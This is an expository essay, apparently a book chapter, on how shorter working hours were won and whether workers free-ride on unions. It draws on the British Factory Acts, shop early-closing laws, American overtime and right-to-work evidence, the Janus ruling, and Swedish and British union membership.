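A law that changes hours for a whole country comes closer to what Mill had in mind. In the 1980s, Japan had one of the longest working years of any rich country, and by some estimates overwork killed as many as 10,000 people a year. From 1988 Japan cut the standard working week from 48 hours to 40, and employers had to pay 25 percent extra for hours beyond that. The new standard covered most employers by 1994. Korea cut its standard week from 44 hours to 40, with a 50 percent premium for overtime, starting with workplaces of 1,000 or more employees in 2004.

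In *Does Labor Legislation Benefit Workers?* (2014), Hamermesh, Kawaguchi and Lee asked whether these laws made the workers they targeted more satisfied with their lives. They used surveys from before and after each change, in which people rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The surveys didn't show whose hours the law had cut, so the economists used earlier data to estimate how likely each person was to have worked the affected hours, based on characteristics such as age, sex and education. Middle-aged men and more educated workers were the most likely to have worked those hours.

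Average life satisfaction fell a lot in Japan and a little in Korea over the period. But the 2014 version of *Does Labor Legislation Benefit Workers?* concluded that satisfaction "may have increased" among the workers most likely to be affected, relative to everyone else. The abstract of the 2017 version states the increase without the "may have". Korean data that followed the same people over time gave the same result, and there was some evidence that wives were happier when their husbands worked less.

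The Korean evidence is more convincing than the Japanese evidence. A one standard deviation increase in a person's estimated chance of being affected went with a fall of 2.2 hours in the working week in Korea, but only 0.4 hours in Japan. Japan's economy also stagnated in the 1990s, which may have hurt some of the comparison groups more than it hurt educated middle-aged men. The Korean study has a weakness too, because its first large survey was in 2003, when people already knew about the law.

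If employers already offered the hours that workers wanted, as in the competitive argument in the last section, a cut in hours should not have made workers better off. But higher overtime pay could have made them more satisfied. A Japanese employee who kept working 48 hours would have earned 48 hours' pay before the change and 50 afterwards, because his last eight hours now paid a quarter more. Employers could cancel this gain by lowering the basic hourly wage by 4 percent, and Hamermesh and colleagues cite evidence that hourly wages do fall when overtime becomes more expensive.

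They suggest that a rat race could explain why shorter hours made people happier, and that employers may also have had enough power to impose longer hours than workers wanted. Workers in a rat race need a limit that binds their colleagues too. If the employer is the problem, though, a worker might be just as happy with a law that let him alone refuse overtime.

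## How shorter hours were won

Mill thought a law might be the only way to get a nine-hour day, and said that nobody in Britain had asked for such a law. In 1871, engineering workers in Newcastle won a nine-hour day by striking. British textile workers already had a legal limit on their hours by then, though Parliament had taken seventeen years to make it effective. Shopkeepers repeatedly agreed to close early, but went back to late hours when a few neighbours stayed open.

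Employers did much of the cheating on limits to working hours, although Mill had worried about workers who would stay for the tenth hour. A limit had to bind owners first, because a factory worker could hardly work late unless the owner kept the engine running. Owners also had a collective action problem, since one who stopped early alone could lose business to rivals who didn't.

### The Factory Acts

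Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but, as Karl Marx noted in *Capital Volume One*, voted no money to carry them out. Local magistrates were supposed to appoint people to visit the mills. According to Victorine Jeans in *Factory Act Legislation* (1892), the magistrates neglected to, and the laws had almost no effect.

The Factory Act of 1833 covered cotton, wool, flax and silk mills. It limited children under 13 to eight hours a day and young people under 18 to twelve, and it created inspectors who answered to the government, though only four of them. Lord Ashley, who led the parliamentary campaign for shorter hours, told the Commons that the inspectors' reports for 1835 showed convictions against one mill-owner in eleven. He thought there would have been many more if the magistrates had not so often had ties to the trade.

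Convictions did little good when the fines were small. One owner told an inspector that an extra ten minutes a day would earn him £1,000 a year. If he had a one in eleven chance of being convicted each year, only a fine of more than £11,000 would have made the extra time unprofitable on average. Inspectors reported that owners reasoned this way. They counted on not being caught, and could see from other people's fines that they would still profit if they were.

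The Act also made breaches hard to find. An owner could schedule a child's eight hours at any time between 5:30 a.m. and 8:30 p.m. Many owners moved children in and out of the mill several times a day, a practice known as the relay system. An inspector who found a child at work in the evening couldn't tell how long the child had already worked. In 1844 the inspectors told the Home Secretary that they couldn't enforce the law. Some owners who had obeyed it petitioned Parliament about unfair competition from those who hadn't.

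Parliament responded with rules that were easier to check. Under the Act of 1844, the working day of every child and young person in a mill began when the first of them started work. The owner had to set his clock by a public one, such as that at the nearest railway station, and post a notice of working hours and mealtimes. The Act also put women under the twelve-hour limit. Men's hours usually followed, because a mill couldn't run for long without the women and children. Over the next three years twelve hours became the normal day, although Jeans thought this owed as much to bad trade, which gave owners little reason to run longer, as to the Act.

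In 1847 Parliament cut the limit for women and young people to ten hours, starting in May 1848. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, had 10,270 men in 181 mills questioned about the change. About 70 percent preferred ten hours, and very few wanted to go back to twelve.

The workers' pay had fallen, though Mill assumed it would not. Men who had earned 10 shillings a week lost a shilling in a general wage cut and another 1s. 6d. for the shorter day, yet many of them still said they would rather work ten hours. Some owners kept their men for twelve to fifteen hours after the women had gone home. Most of these men told Horner, an inspector, that they would prefer ten hours for less money, but that somebody out of work would take their place if they refused the longer day. These workers fit the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma, since they wanted the time more than the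 pay and feared dismissal. They may have told Horner what they thought he wanted to hear, but the owners' opposing evidence was worse. One man who had signed a petition against the Act said he would have lost his job if he hadn't.

Many owners then defied the law by bringing back relays. In August 1848 the Home Secretary told inspectors not to prosecute over relays unless they had reason to believe that people were working more than the legal hours. The inspector for Scotland complied, but the English inspectors kept prosecuting. Horner brought ten prosecutions in seven districts, and the magistrates supported him in one. In Stockport, a cotton-spinner named Eskrigge devised a relay scheme, sat on the bench that acquitted another spinner of using it, and then introduced it in his own mill. Marx thought the bench's composition broke an earlier rule that barred mill-owners from judging factory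 cases, but Jeans says the Act of 1833 had failed to renew that rule.

Horner gave up prosecuting. In the spring of 1849 he counted 114 owners in his district who worked by shifts, and said the number was growing fast. Their mills generally ran for thirteen and a half hours a day. In February 1850 the Court of Exchequer ruled that the wording of the 1844 Act didn't forbid relays, and owners who had held back until then adopted them too. Since compliance collapsed along with enforcement, the owners were probably in a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game.

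A compromise Act in 1850 ended the relays. Women and young people could work only between six in the morning and six in the evening, with an hour and a half for meals that everyone took at the same time. On Saturdays they had to stop at two, which made a 60-hour week. The workers accepted an extra half hour of work on weekdays, but they got a rule that an inspector could check by seeing who was still in the mill just after six in the evening. Jeans dates effective factory legislation from this Act.

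Owners still cheated in small ways. An inspector's report describes one kind of owner who started a quarter of an hour early, finished a quarter of an hour late and trimmed mealtimes, gaining 5 hours and 40 minutes a week, or about 9 percent of the legal week. Even with this cheating, the legal limit was recognizable, which it hadn't been in 1849.

### Manufacturers who asked for a law

In 1863, 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked the government to limit children's work in their own industry. They wrote that they deplored the evils of the existing system but couldn't prevent them "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". Parliament brought the potteries under the Factory Acts the next year.

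The employers were making Mill's argument, and Marx quoted them as proof that competition left a single firm no choice. The passage is good evidence of what the firms believed but weaker evidence that an agreement would have failed, because it doesn't mention an attempt at one. Large firms may also support regulation because it hurts small ones, as Marvel argued about the textile mills. The law the employers wanted also did more than protect children. Sidney Webb says in *The Regulation of the Hours of Labour* that its framers deliberately stopped the men from working very long hours for four days and taking the other two off, as many potters liked to do.

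In 1871, when the price of cotton was rising, the cotton manufacturers in Blackburn all agreed to run their mills for shorter hours until about the end of November. Marx doesn't report that anyone broke the agreement. It stopped firms from competing through long hours, but the richer ones, which spun their own yarn as well as weaving it, took advantage of the drop in output to expand at the expense of small firms. The small owners then urged their own workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised them money for the campaign.

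### Nine hours by strike

The engineers of Newcastle and the surrounding towns went on strike in May 1871 for a nine-hour day, or 54 hours a week. They organized through a Nine Hours League, led by the engineer John Burnett. Many of its members belonged to no union. The employers, the best known of whom was the arms manufacturer Sir William Armstrong, brought in workmen from abroad, but the strikers persuaded many of them to go home. After about five months the employers agreed to the nine-hour day, and engineering firms in other towns soon did the same.

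So Mill was wrong if he meant that only an Act of Parliament could shorten the day. But he had allowed for other kinds of enforcement, and the League had one. Each employer lost output for as long as he held out, and a workman who went in to work had to live among neighbours going without wages. Breaches were easy to detect because everyone could see who walked through the gates.

Keeping the day short after the strike was harder. Webb wrote around 1890 that overtime had "largely neutralised" the gains of the nine-hours movement in nearly all the large organized trades. The normal day had become mainly a way of calculating pay. Mill had feared something very close to this, but he expected the extra work to push the hourly rate back down. If a union could hold the rate, its members lost the leisure but kept the money, and some may have preferred that.

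The engineers' next campaign failed. In 1897 their union, the Amalgamated Society of Engineers, pressed employers in London for an eight-hour day. A new national federation of engineering employers responded by locking out union men in other parts of the country. The dispute lasted from July until January 1898, when the union withdrew its demand. The engineers had been able to stop one town's works for five months, but they couldn't outlast employers across the country. The employers had also kept an agreement among themselves. Any firm could have reopened by granting the eight-hour day, but enough of them refused for six months to beat the union.

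### A strike or an Act of Parliament

In *The Eight Hours Day* (1891), Sidney Webb and the journalist Harold Cox predicted that unions would struggle to win the eight-hour day, and pointed to a recent strike on three Scottish railways. The men, who usually worked 14 hours a day and sometimes 19 or 20, asked for ten. They had public sympathy and large funds, and they struck when it would hurt the companies most, but after five weeks they gave in completely.

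Webb and Cox preferred a law for several reasons. Only a small proportion of workers belonged to a union, and even strong unions had been unable to stop overtime. Winning eight hours trade by trade would take a series of strikes, and the public would suffer from each without having a say. A majority of trade unionists had also formally declared for an Act of Parliament. In support of the eight-hour campaign, Webb also quoted the politician John Morley, who had borrowed Mill's point about the guarantee that a law provides.

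Sidney and Beatrice Webb compared laws with union bargains more generally in *Industrial Democracy* (1897). They thought a law was slower and harder to get than a bargain with employers, because its supporters had to win over Parliament. Once passed, it covered every firm in the trade, including those with no union members, and was more likely to survive a slump. With a bargain, the union might have to fight for the same rule again whenever trade turned bad.

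The history of the textile mills supports only part of the Webbs' case. The ten-hours law covered every mill, but it nearly collapsed within two years because magistrates wouldn't convict. Their case is strongest for the period after 1850, when the rule was clear and inspectors could enforce it.

### Shops that couldn't close early

Shopkeepers resemble Mill's workers more closely than mill-owners do, because many worked in their own shops. A Commons committee found in 1886 that hours in many districts reached 85 a week. Shopkeepers also had less reason than factory workers to worry about lost income. Sir John Lubbock, a banker and MP who led the early-closing campaign in Parliament, argued that people who bought their tea between eight and ten at night would buy it between six and eight instead.

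Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, reports that an MP told the Commons in 1888 about drapers in one district of South London who had agreed to close early. At first, 250 shops did so. Then a newcomer opened a shop and kept it open late to get the evening trade. His next-door neighbour soon did the same, then others. Within a few weeks the only shops still closing early belonged to the committee of the drapers' association, which met and resolved unanimously that only legislation would shorten the hours.

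An invented example shows why one shop could do so much damage. Suppose each of 251 drapers sells 10 units of goods a day, 1 of them after eight o'clock. If 250 close at eight, most late customers come earlier, but one in ten still prefers to shop late and goes to the one open shop. Its late sales rise from 1 unit to about 25. If a neighbour opens too, they sell about 12 each, still far more than 1. Every draper has a reason to reopen until they are all back to selling 1 unit after eight. A draper who alone broke the agreement therefore gained far more than a worker who did so in Mill's factory, where the gain was only slight.

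Anyone could see a lit shop window, so the drapers didn't need an inspector to find the breach. They failed because they could not punish a man who had never joined their agreement or keep him from running a shop on their street.

Lubbock had plenty of evidence that shopkeepers wanted a law. A canvass of over 400 tradesmen in Holloway and Finsbury Park found 95 percent in favour of closing at eight. In Liverpool, 1,770 shops supported the proposal and 200 opposed it. Chemists favoured it by 1,330 to 700, although nearly three quarters of those asked never replied. An opponent who reported a majority of seven to one against it in St Pancras had counted only 88 tradesmen. Supporters of early closing collected many of these figures, and a shopkeeper risked nothing by telling them he agreed. The Early Closing Association's change of mind is more persuasive. It had opposed legislation until 1887,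 then asked 2,000 small shopkeepers in the poorest and latest-closing parts of London and found a substantial majority for the bill.

The bill didn't pass. Parliament had already limited young shop workers to 74 hours a week, but The Spectator pointed out in May 1886 that the bill setting that limit proposed a fine of 20 shillings and no inspectors. Webb later described the limit as nominal and unenforced.

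Lubbock, by then Lord Avebury, proposed a different plan, in which two thirds of the shopkeepers in a district could ask their local authority to make everyone close (Hansard, 1900). He would have preferred a simple majority, but according to Hansard (1903), he thought small shopkeepers valued a safeguard like this because nobody could then use the law against their wishes.

The Shop Hours Act of 1904 adopted the two-thirds rule. A local authority could order shops to close at a fixed hour if the occupiers of at least two thirds of the affected shops approved. The hour could be no earlier than seven in the evening, or one in the afternoon on one day a week. The Home Secretary had to confirm each order, and Parliament could still have it cancelled.

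In the Lords debate on the bill, also in Hansard, some peers objected that a majority might ruin the people it outvoted. Lord Wemyss complained that the law would shut the small shop of a widow who employed nobody. Lord Balfour of Burleigh saw no harm in letting such people read the newspaper in their back parlours while they waited for a late customer. The experience of the South London drapers showed the harm, but he had a point about the smallest shops, some of which lived on the trade they picked up after the big shops had closed. Avebury replied that large shopkeepers could leave the late work to their assistants, so small ones needed the law more. The Home Secretary cited a Lords committee of 1901, which had found that small shopkeepers were no less anxious for legislation than the others (Hansard, 1904).

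The Act did much less than its supporters hoped. Hansard (1907) gives the government's figures for its first two years in England and Wales: 112 orders, covering 9,000 shops and perhaps 15,000 people, when there were some 800,000 shop assistants. Another 364 local authorities had done nothing. In Dover, 24 of the 28 hairdressers applied for an order, and the council decided they hadn't made a case for one. Salford had to give up its order because Manchester, next door, wouldn't make one. London had 29 authorities, so a shopkeeper might have to close while his competitor across the street stayed open.

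An order was also easier to lose than to win, because it took two thirds of the shopkeepers to get one, but if a majority later opposed it, the council had to apply for its removal. Enforcement may have been poor as well. The Labour leader Keir Hardie suggested in Parliament that people often broke the orders and went unpunished because nobody knew who was supposed to prosecute, but the Home Secretary replied that he had received no such reports (Hansard, 1906).

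Avebury was more satisfied with the Act than most. Hansard's *The Shop Hours Act* records that by late 1908 he counted 173 orders, which he thought a fair result for a law that forced no council to act. He had also expected the Act to have an effect even where no order was made, because neighbours could now threaten an obstinate shopkeeper with one. If he was right, the number of orders understates the Act's effect, but no one seems to have measured how often such threats succeeded.

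In 1911 a Home Office minister told the Commons that the Act had "altogether failed". His reasons included the apathy of local councils and the opposition of small shops, but he thought that opposition mattered less than the difficulty shopkeepers had in acting together (Hansard, 1911). He said traders were jealous of each other, few had an organization to do the preliminary work, and "no man particularly likes to take the initiative". Olson would have expected this, since an early-closing order benefits every shopkeeper in the district, including those who don't help collect signatures. The Act gave shopkeepers a way to bind one another, but getting anyone to use it was a second collective action problem.

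By 1907, hairdressers had more orders than all other trades combined. They may have found them easier to get because they competed only with each other, while grocers also competed with other kinds of shops that sold tea.

The minister proposed to send Home Office officials to bring shopkeepers together and draft orders for them. Orders became more common under the Shops Act of 1912. By February 1924 the Home Secretary had confirmed 1,086 in England and Wales, including orders for weekly half-holidays, and had wholly revoked 98, according to Hansard (1924). Meanwhile, the First World War had brought general early closing to save coal. A speaker in Hansard (1920) found it discreditable that the country had done this to save coal when it wouldn't do it for shopkeepers or their assistants. The *Shops Act, 1950* later made every shop close by one o'clock on one weekday a week, whether or not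 shopkeepers had organized.

### Shorter hours in the United States

American working hours fell quickly in the 1910s without a general law limiting them. Fewer than a tenth of manufacturing workers had a week of 48 hours or less in 1909, and about half did by 1919. In *Winning the Eight-Hour Day, 1909–1919* (1990), the economic historian Robert Whaples compared changes across cities and industries and attributed about half of the fall to rising wages in the wartime boom, about a fifth to the drop in immigration and about a seventh to the growth of unions. Electrification and government policy also contributed.

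Whaples' results are the best evidence in the history of working hours for the view that employers will offer a shorter day when workers are able to insist on one. If Mill's problem depended only on the number of workers, it should have been as severe in 1919 as in 1909. But scarce labour made dismissal less frightening, and lower immigration left employers with fewer people to replace workers who wanted shorter hours. The results also leave room for collective action, since unions and government policy both mattered.

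In 1938 Congress passed a general law, the Fair Labor Standards Act. It allowed long weeks but required employers to pay time and a half for hours beyond a weekly standard, which fell from 44 to 40 by 1940. Workers who didn't get their overtime pay could sue for twice the amount owed, so those who knew about a violation had a reason to report it.

The economist Dora Costa (2000) compared wholesale trade, which the Act covered, with retail trade, which was largely exempt. Long weeks became less common in wholesale trade relative to retail. The effect was stronger in the South, where the Act's minimum wage prevented many employers from offsetting the overtime premium by cutting the basic hourly rate. So the law did shorten hours, but the Depression had already brought the usual week in manufacturing below 40 hours before it took effect.

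### A limit that employers ignore

Chinese law sets a standard week of 40 hours and allows at most 36 hours of overtime a month. Many technology companies have expected employees to work "996", from nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week. Even with two hours of breaks a day, that is a 60-hour week and about 87 hours of overtime a month, more than twice the limit.

In 2019 programmers protested by listing companies that used the 996 schedule on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Jack Ma, the co-founder of the online retailer Alibaba, called 996 a blessing. In August 2021 the Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry published model cases showing that the schedule was illegal. In one case, a courier company had dismissed an employee for refusing to work it, and he won 8,000 yuan, one month's pay.

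A Chinese company has little reason to cut hours when it risks only a month's pay per lawsuit and hardly anybody sues. Workers who sue may lose their jobs and struggle to find others, and they can't form an independent union to share the risk because the law allows only the official federation. Official figures put the average week at Chinese enterprises at about 49 hours in 2024, slightly above the legal maximum, which works out at a little over 48 hours without special permission. In 2025 a few large firms, including the appliance maker Midea, began telling staff to go home on time.

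The Chinese programmers had a law on their side, but it carried no effective penalty. The Newcastle engineers won a nine-hour day without one, by making long days expensive for employers and strike-breaking unpleasant for other workers. Organized workers could therefore sometimes succeed without the state. Almost all the South London drapers agreed, and every breach was visible from the pavement, but their agreement lasted only a few weeks. The American boom of the 1910s is the main exception to the need for enforcement, because hours fell then largely without binding rules.

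## Whether workers free-ride on their unions

After the Newcastle engineers won their nine-hour day, firms in other towns soon granted it to men who had lost no wages fighting for it. Olson's theory predicts that workers will likewise avoid paying dues to any large union if they can, while still taking the pay and hours it wins. Several governments have forbidden compulsory fees, so there is now a fair amount of evidence on whether workers pay voluntarily.

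### What a non-payer gets

American law makes free riding easy. If most workers in a workplace choose a union, it bargains for all of them, including those who voted against it. Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2022), in *Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting*, point out that everyone under the contract gets the same pay, benefits and access to grievance procedures, which workers use to challenge an employer's decisions. A non-member mainly gives up a vote inside the union and any extras it offers only to members.

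Mark Janus, a child support specialist in Illinois who later challenged the fee in the Supreme Court, had to pay a union $44.58 a month although he wasn't a member. That was about 78 percent of full dues, so full dues were about $57 a month, or $685 a year. Comparisons of similar workers usually find that union members earn about 15 percent more than non-members. The median full-time non-union wage in 2025 was $1,174 a week, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), and 15 percent of that is about $9,200 a year.

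Suppose a union raises the pay of each of 1,000 workers by $9,200 a year, and that its gains are proportional to the dues it collects. One member's $685 in annual dues then adds $9,200 to the group's total pay, but only $9.20 of that goes to him. He would be about $676 a year better off if he stopped paying. If all 1,000 stopped, each would save $685 in dues but lose $9,200 in pay.

A union shop takes this choice away. The employer can hire anyone, but a new worker must join the union or pay it a fee within a set time, such as 30 days. In 1947 the Taft–Hartley Act banned the stricter closed shop and allowed the union shop on certain conditions. Under a union shop, the union could demand a worker's dismissal only for failing to pay the entry fee or dues.

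### Ballots on compulsory payment

One of the conditions was a secret ballot. A union couldn't negotiate a union shop until a majority of all eligible workers had voted for it, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections, held 46,119 of these ballots between August 1947 and October 1951. Workers authorized the union shop in 44,795 of them, or 97 percent.

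The NLRB's *Sixteenth Annual Report of the National Labor Relations Board* (1952) records that 5,071,988 of 6,542,564 eligible workers voted in favour. The text gives this as 77.5 percent of those voting, but the report's own table shows that it is a percentage of those eligible. About 91 percent of valid votes were in favour. Support fell from 94 percent of valid votes in the first year to 87 percent in the year to June 1951. In that last year, large workplaces were at least as likely as small ones to vote in favour, since the 96.6 percent of ballots that succeeded covered 97.7 percent of the eligible workers.

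These figures probably overstate support among union-represented workers in general, because unions chose when to ask for a ballot. In the year to June 1951, they or other petitioners withdrew about one request in ten. But workers who disliked a union shop could petition for a ballot to end it. The NLRB received only eight such petitions that year, though an objector who organized one would have faced a collective action problem too.

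*The First Sixty Years*, a history of the agency, calls the ballots burdensome and not very useful, since nearly all had the same result. Congress abolished the requirement in October 1951. Robert Taft, one of the two men the 1947 Act is named after, had introduced the bill with Hubert Humphrey.

The ballots do not clearly support Olson, because a majority could vote for compulsory dues even if most workers would pay voluntarily. A free rider may vote for compulsory dues for the same reason that Mill's worker might vote for a nine-hours law, and players in some laboratory experiments also vote for penalties on themselves. But a free rider has reason to vote this way only if he expects the union to weaken without compulsion. Suppose a union needs $600,000 a year to represent 1,000 workers. If nobody would pay voluntarily, all 1,000 should vote for compulsory dues of $600, provided the union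 is worth more than that to each of them. If instead 750 would pay $800 each anyway and 250 would pay nothing, compulsory dues would save each payer $200 and cost each free rider $600, so 75 percent would vote in favour.

The actual result, 77.5 percent, is consistent with either explanation. A large majority thought everyone should pay for the union, but we can't tell from the ballots how many of them would have stopped paying if they had been free to.

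### Right-to-work laws

Taft–Hartley also let states ban the union shop, through what supporters call right-to-work laws. In a state with such a law, a worker can refuse to pay the union and still get everything in its contract. Most of the early laws were in the South. Unions now cover less than a quarter of workers in education and public administration in right-to-work states, compared with about half elsewhere. Free riding can't explain the whole gap, because states where unions were already unpopular were more likely to pass the laws.

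Fortin and colleagues got around part of this problem by studying Indiana, Michigan, Wisconsin, West Virginia and Kentucky, which adopted the laws between 2011 and 2017. They used a national household survey to compare changes in union coverage in these five states with changes in states that never had such laws, adjusting for workers' education, occupation, industry and other characteristics. The two groups of states had followed similar trends before the laws. Relative to the other states, coverage then fell by 1.7 percentage points in the first year and by 4.0 points after five years. Unions had covered between a tenth and a fifth of workers in the five states, so the loss was substantial, but most of the coverage remained.

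The result depends heavily on Wisconsin's public sector. Coverage fell by an average of 6.2 points among public employees in the five states and by only 0.8 points in the private sector. But Wisconsin's 2011 law, Act 10, also restricted what public unions could bargain over and made them win a vote every year to keep their status. When Fortin and colleagues left out Wisconsin's public employees, the effects were much smaller and often statistically insignificant. They also warn that five states are too few for precise estimates.

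Their study doesn't count free riders either. It measures how many workers are covered by a union contract, and a worker who stops paying dues is still covered, so membership could fall a lot before coverage fell at all. Coverage would fall later, if a union with less money organized fewer new workplaces or lost some it already had.

Fortin and colleagues review earlier studies that disagree about this later effect. One found that the laws adopted between 1951 and 1977 eventually cut the share of workers in unions by 5 to 10 percentage points, while a more recent one using newer methods found no significant effect.

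If the laws weaken unions, they should also lower pay. Fortin and colleagues estimate that wages fell by a little over 1 percent in the five states. Wexler (2022), in *Wage and Employment Effects of Right-to-Work Laws in the 2010s*, used administrative data from employers and found that earnings fell mostly in industries with high union coverage, in line with the fall in coverage. Rinz, in *The Effects of “Right to Work” Laws on Wages*, concludes that the laws that followed Taft–Hartley probably lowered wages slightly on average.

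Some of the workers who lost pay may not have had a union. Fortin and colleagues also compared industries that the laws affect a lot with industries they hardly affect. They estimated that unions' effect on wages was about twice as large as the usual comparisons suggest. They attribute the difference to non-union employers paying more when they fear that a union might organize their staff. If they are right, a union's free riders include workers in other firms, and a union shop can't require those workers to pay dues.

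### After Janus

In June 2018 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Janus. Public employers could no longer deduct union fees from anyone who hadn't agreed to pay, which in effect made every state a right-to-work state for government workers. Non-members who had been paying fees stopped unless they chose to continue. Members could now resign and owe nothing, although many unions accept cancellations only at certain times of year.

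Public-sector union membership fell only slightly after the Supreme Court's 2018 Janus ruling ended mandatory fees for nonmembers, from 34.4 percent of government workers in 2017 to 32.9 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If most members had been paying only because the alternative was a fee, membership should have collapsed. The 2025 figure was 0.7 points higher than the year before, but the comparison isn't exact because a government shutdown prevented data collection that October. In the private sector, where the ruling didn't apply, 5.9 percent of workers were members.

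The same survey gives a rough upper limit on how many government workers free-ride. Across both sectors, unions represented 16.5 million people, of whom 1.8 million weren't members. Even if all 1.8 million had worked for the government, the 7.3 million public-sector members, none of whom had to join, would still have made up four fifths of the government workers whom unions represented.

This is a problem for Olson's theory, but the survey relies on people knowing whether a union contract covers them, and someone who pays nothing and has never read the contract may not know. Union records can show much more free-riding. The American Federation of Government Employees, the largest union of federal workers, represents well over twice as many people as pay it dues, and federal employees have never had to pay. Congress sets most federal pay, so these workers may decline to pay dues because the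 union can win less for them. But Olson's explanation is different. In his theory, a member of a large group gets back almost nothing from his own dues whether the union wins a lot or a little, so a more valuable contract shouldn't make him more willing to pay.

Opponents of compulsory fees point to Illinois, Janus's state. Smith (2026), in *Illinois at near record-low union membership in 2025*, reports that 13.1 percent of the state's workers were union members in 2025, just above the record low of 12.8 percent in 2023. The 13.1 percent figure combines public and private employees, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its state estimates for 2025 rest on few observations.

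Habit could also explain why some members stayed after the ruling. A member who did nothing in 2018 kept paying dues through payroll deductions. But by 2025, many government workers had been hired after the ruling and had to actively decide to join. Comparing the share of these workers who joined with the share of existing members who stayed would show how much of the remaining membership was due to habit.

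### Where unions run unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance can serve as a selective incentive to join a union. In the Ghent system, named after the Belgian city where it began, unions run this insurance with a state subsidy. Sweden, Denmark and Finland have versions of it. Union contracts cover about nine in ten Swedish workers, members or not, and nobody has to pay the union. Yet about 77 percent of employees belonged to a union in 2006.

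Swedes can legally join an unemployment fund without joining the union linked to it, but many seem to have treated the two memberships as inseparable. In January 2007 a new government sharply raised the funds' fees and ended tax relief on both the fees and union dues. By 2008 the share of workers in unions had fallen to about 71 percent, a very fast drop for Sweden.

So the price mattered, but by a rough estimate more than nine in ten members kept paying for a union whose contract they would have got for nothing. Some may not have known that they could keep the insurance alone. Neighboring Norway offers a rough comparison. It gave up the Ghent system in 1938, and about half of its employees belong to unions today. The insurance may account for some of the gap between the two countries, but many Norwegians join without it.

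Sweden lowered the insurance fees again in 2014 but didn't restore the tax relief, and membership didn't recover. We would expect this from Granovetter's threshold model if people join because most of their workmates have. Someone who took his first job in 2010 met fewer union members than he would have in 2005, and cheaper insurance in 2014 didn't change that. But employment was also moving away from strongly unionized industries, which would have held membership down anyway.

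### Teachers who join for protection

British teachers don't have to join a union either, but more of them were joining. Murphy (2020), in *Why Unions Survive*, explains this by treating membership as legal insurance. A teacher accused of misconduct may need an expert defence to save his career, and a union can offer that defence only to its members.

Suppose that union membership costs £200 a year and covers a legal defence that would otherwise cost a teacher £20,000. If he thinks he has a 1 in 200 chance of needing one each year, the cover is worth £100 a year to him on average, and he may not join. If a newspaper story convinces him that the chance is 1 in 100, the cover is worth £200, or more if he dislikes risk. He may then join even though the union hasn't won him a better contract and he cares no more about his colleagues than before.

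Murphy tested the idea with news stories about allegations against teachers. These stories are more common in some regions and years than others, presumably for reasons that have little to do with union recruitment. For every five stories in a region, teachers there were 2.2 percentage points more likely to be union members the following year. The effect was larger among teachers who shared characteristics with the story. Murphy estimates that the stories can explain 45 percent of the growth in teachers' union membership between 1992 and 2010.

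This is probably the clearest evidence of why anyone joins, because the value of membership changed for particular people while the contract stayed the same. But it leaves most of the growth in membership unexplained, and it doesn't explain why the teachers who were already members in 1992 had joined. The stories could also have made teachers more inclined to stand together because they felt that the public was turning on them.

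American unions are less able to recruit members by offering protection, since they must handle grievances under the contract for members and non-members alike. New York loosened this rule in 2018, letting public-sector unions refuse to represent non-members in some disciplinary cases. If Murphy's explanation holds there too, membership should have risen most in jobs where accusations are common.

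### Telling the reasons apart

Workers who pay union dues without being forced may want a private benefit, may be following the custom of their workplace, or may believe in the union. In 1985 the economist Alison Booth developed the explanation based on custom, in a model where workers who don't join lose standing among their workmates. Only the desire for a private benefit fits easily with Olson's theory, although he recognized that social pressure can work as a selective incentive in groups small enough for people to know each other.

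Membership numbers can't distinguish these motives, since each would lead many people to pay. The motives differ in what should make a worker stop. A worker who wants insurance should leave when it gets more expensive or when he can buy it elsewhere. A worker who follows custom should leave when his workmates do, or when he moves to an office where few people belong. A worker who believes in the union should stay in both cases, and should be more willing to pay when the union is in danger.

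The evidence on custom is the hardest to interpret. People in the same office often make the same choice about paying dues, but they also have the same boss and the same grievances, and may have chosen the job for similar reasons. It would help to follow offices where several members happened to retire at about the same time. If their colleagues then gradually left the union although nothing else had changed, custom was keeping them in.

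To show that workers pay dues out of conviction, researchers would need to find people who pay even though they get nothing in return and nobody at work would know whether they paid. Government workers since the Janus decision come fairly close because payroll deductions are private. But a union representative can usually look up who has joined, and many members get legal help or insurance for their dues.

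The evidence from Murphy's teachers and the Swedish funds supports Olson's claim that selective incentives bring in members. It gives less support to his claim that a large union needs either selective incentives or compulsion. Private benefits would have to be worth around $685 a year to each of several million American government workers to explain why they pay, and nobody has shown that they are. It seems more likely that a modest benefit offsets part of the cost for many members, and that they pay the rest out of custom or conviction.

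### Fees and freedom of association

Those who object to compulsory fees say that a worker is a free rider only if he wants what the union is seeking. Janus argued that he was more like a man "shanghaied for an unwanted voyage". He disagreed with the union's demands at a time when Illinois was deep in debt. A union that bargains with a government is asking for public money, and the Court's majority held that making Janus pay for this bargaining meant making him pay for political speech.

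In an earlier decision, Abood v. Detroit Board of Education (1977), the Supreme Court had tried to avoid this problem by letting public unions charge non-members for bargaining but not for politics. The majority in Janus thought the two could not be separated, because a teacher's pay also affects taxes and school budgets.

Many workers also never chose their union. Sherk (2016), in *Unelected Representatives*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, says that only 6 percent of private-sector workers with a union under federal labour law had ever voted for it. The rest mostly took jobs where a union was already in place. This weakens the argument from the ballots of 1947–1951, since a majority vote in 1948 is poor evidence that someone hired in 1990 consents. Citizens also live under old laws, but they get regular elections, while a union usually keeps its position until workers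 organize a vote to remove it.

The Economic Policy Institute, which supports unions, argued that the law requires a union to represent people who pay it nothing, so somebody else has to bear the cost. It was replying to the Mackinac Center, a free-market institute that said unions could represent everybody without compulsory fees. Events since 2018 suggest that public unions can survive without such fees. But if a fifth of the people a union represents pay nothing, the rest have to pay a quarter more for the same service, which is unfair to them even if the union survives.

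Whether Janus was a free rider depends partly on whether he would have been better off without a union. A worker who gains $9,200 and pays $685 comes out ahead financially, but some workers would have earned as much by bargaining for themselves, and others would give up the money to avoid supporting a cause they oppose. A union can't check whether a worker who claims to be in one of these groups is telling the truth, so a fee that exempted sincere objectors would soon exempt free riders too.

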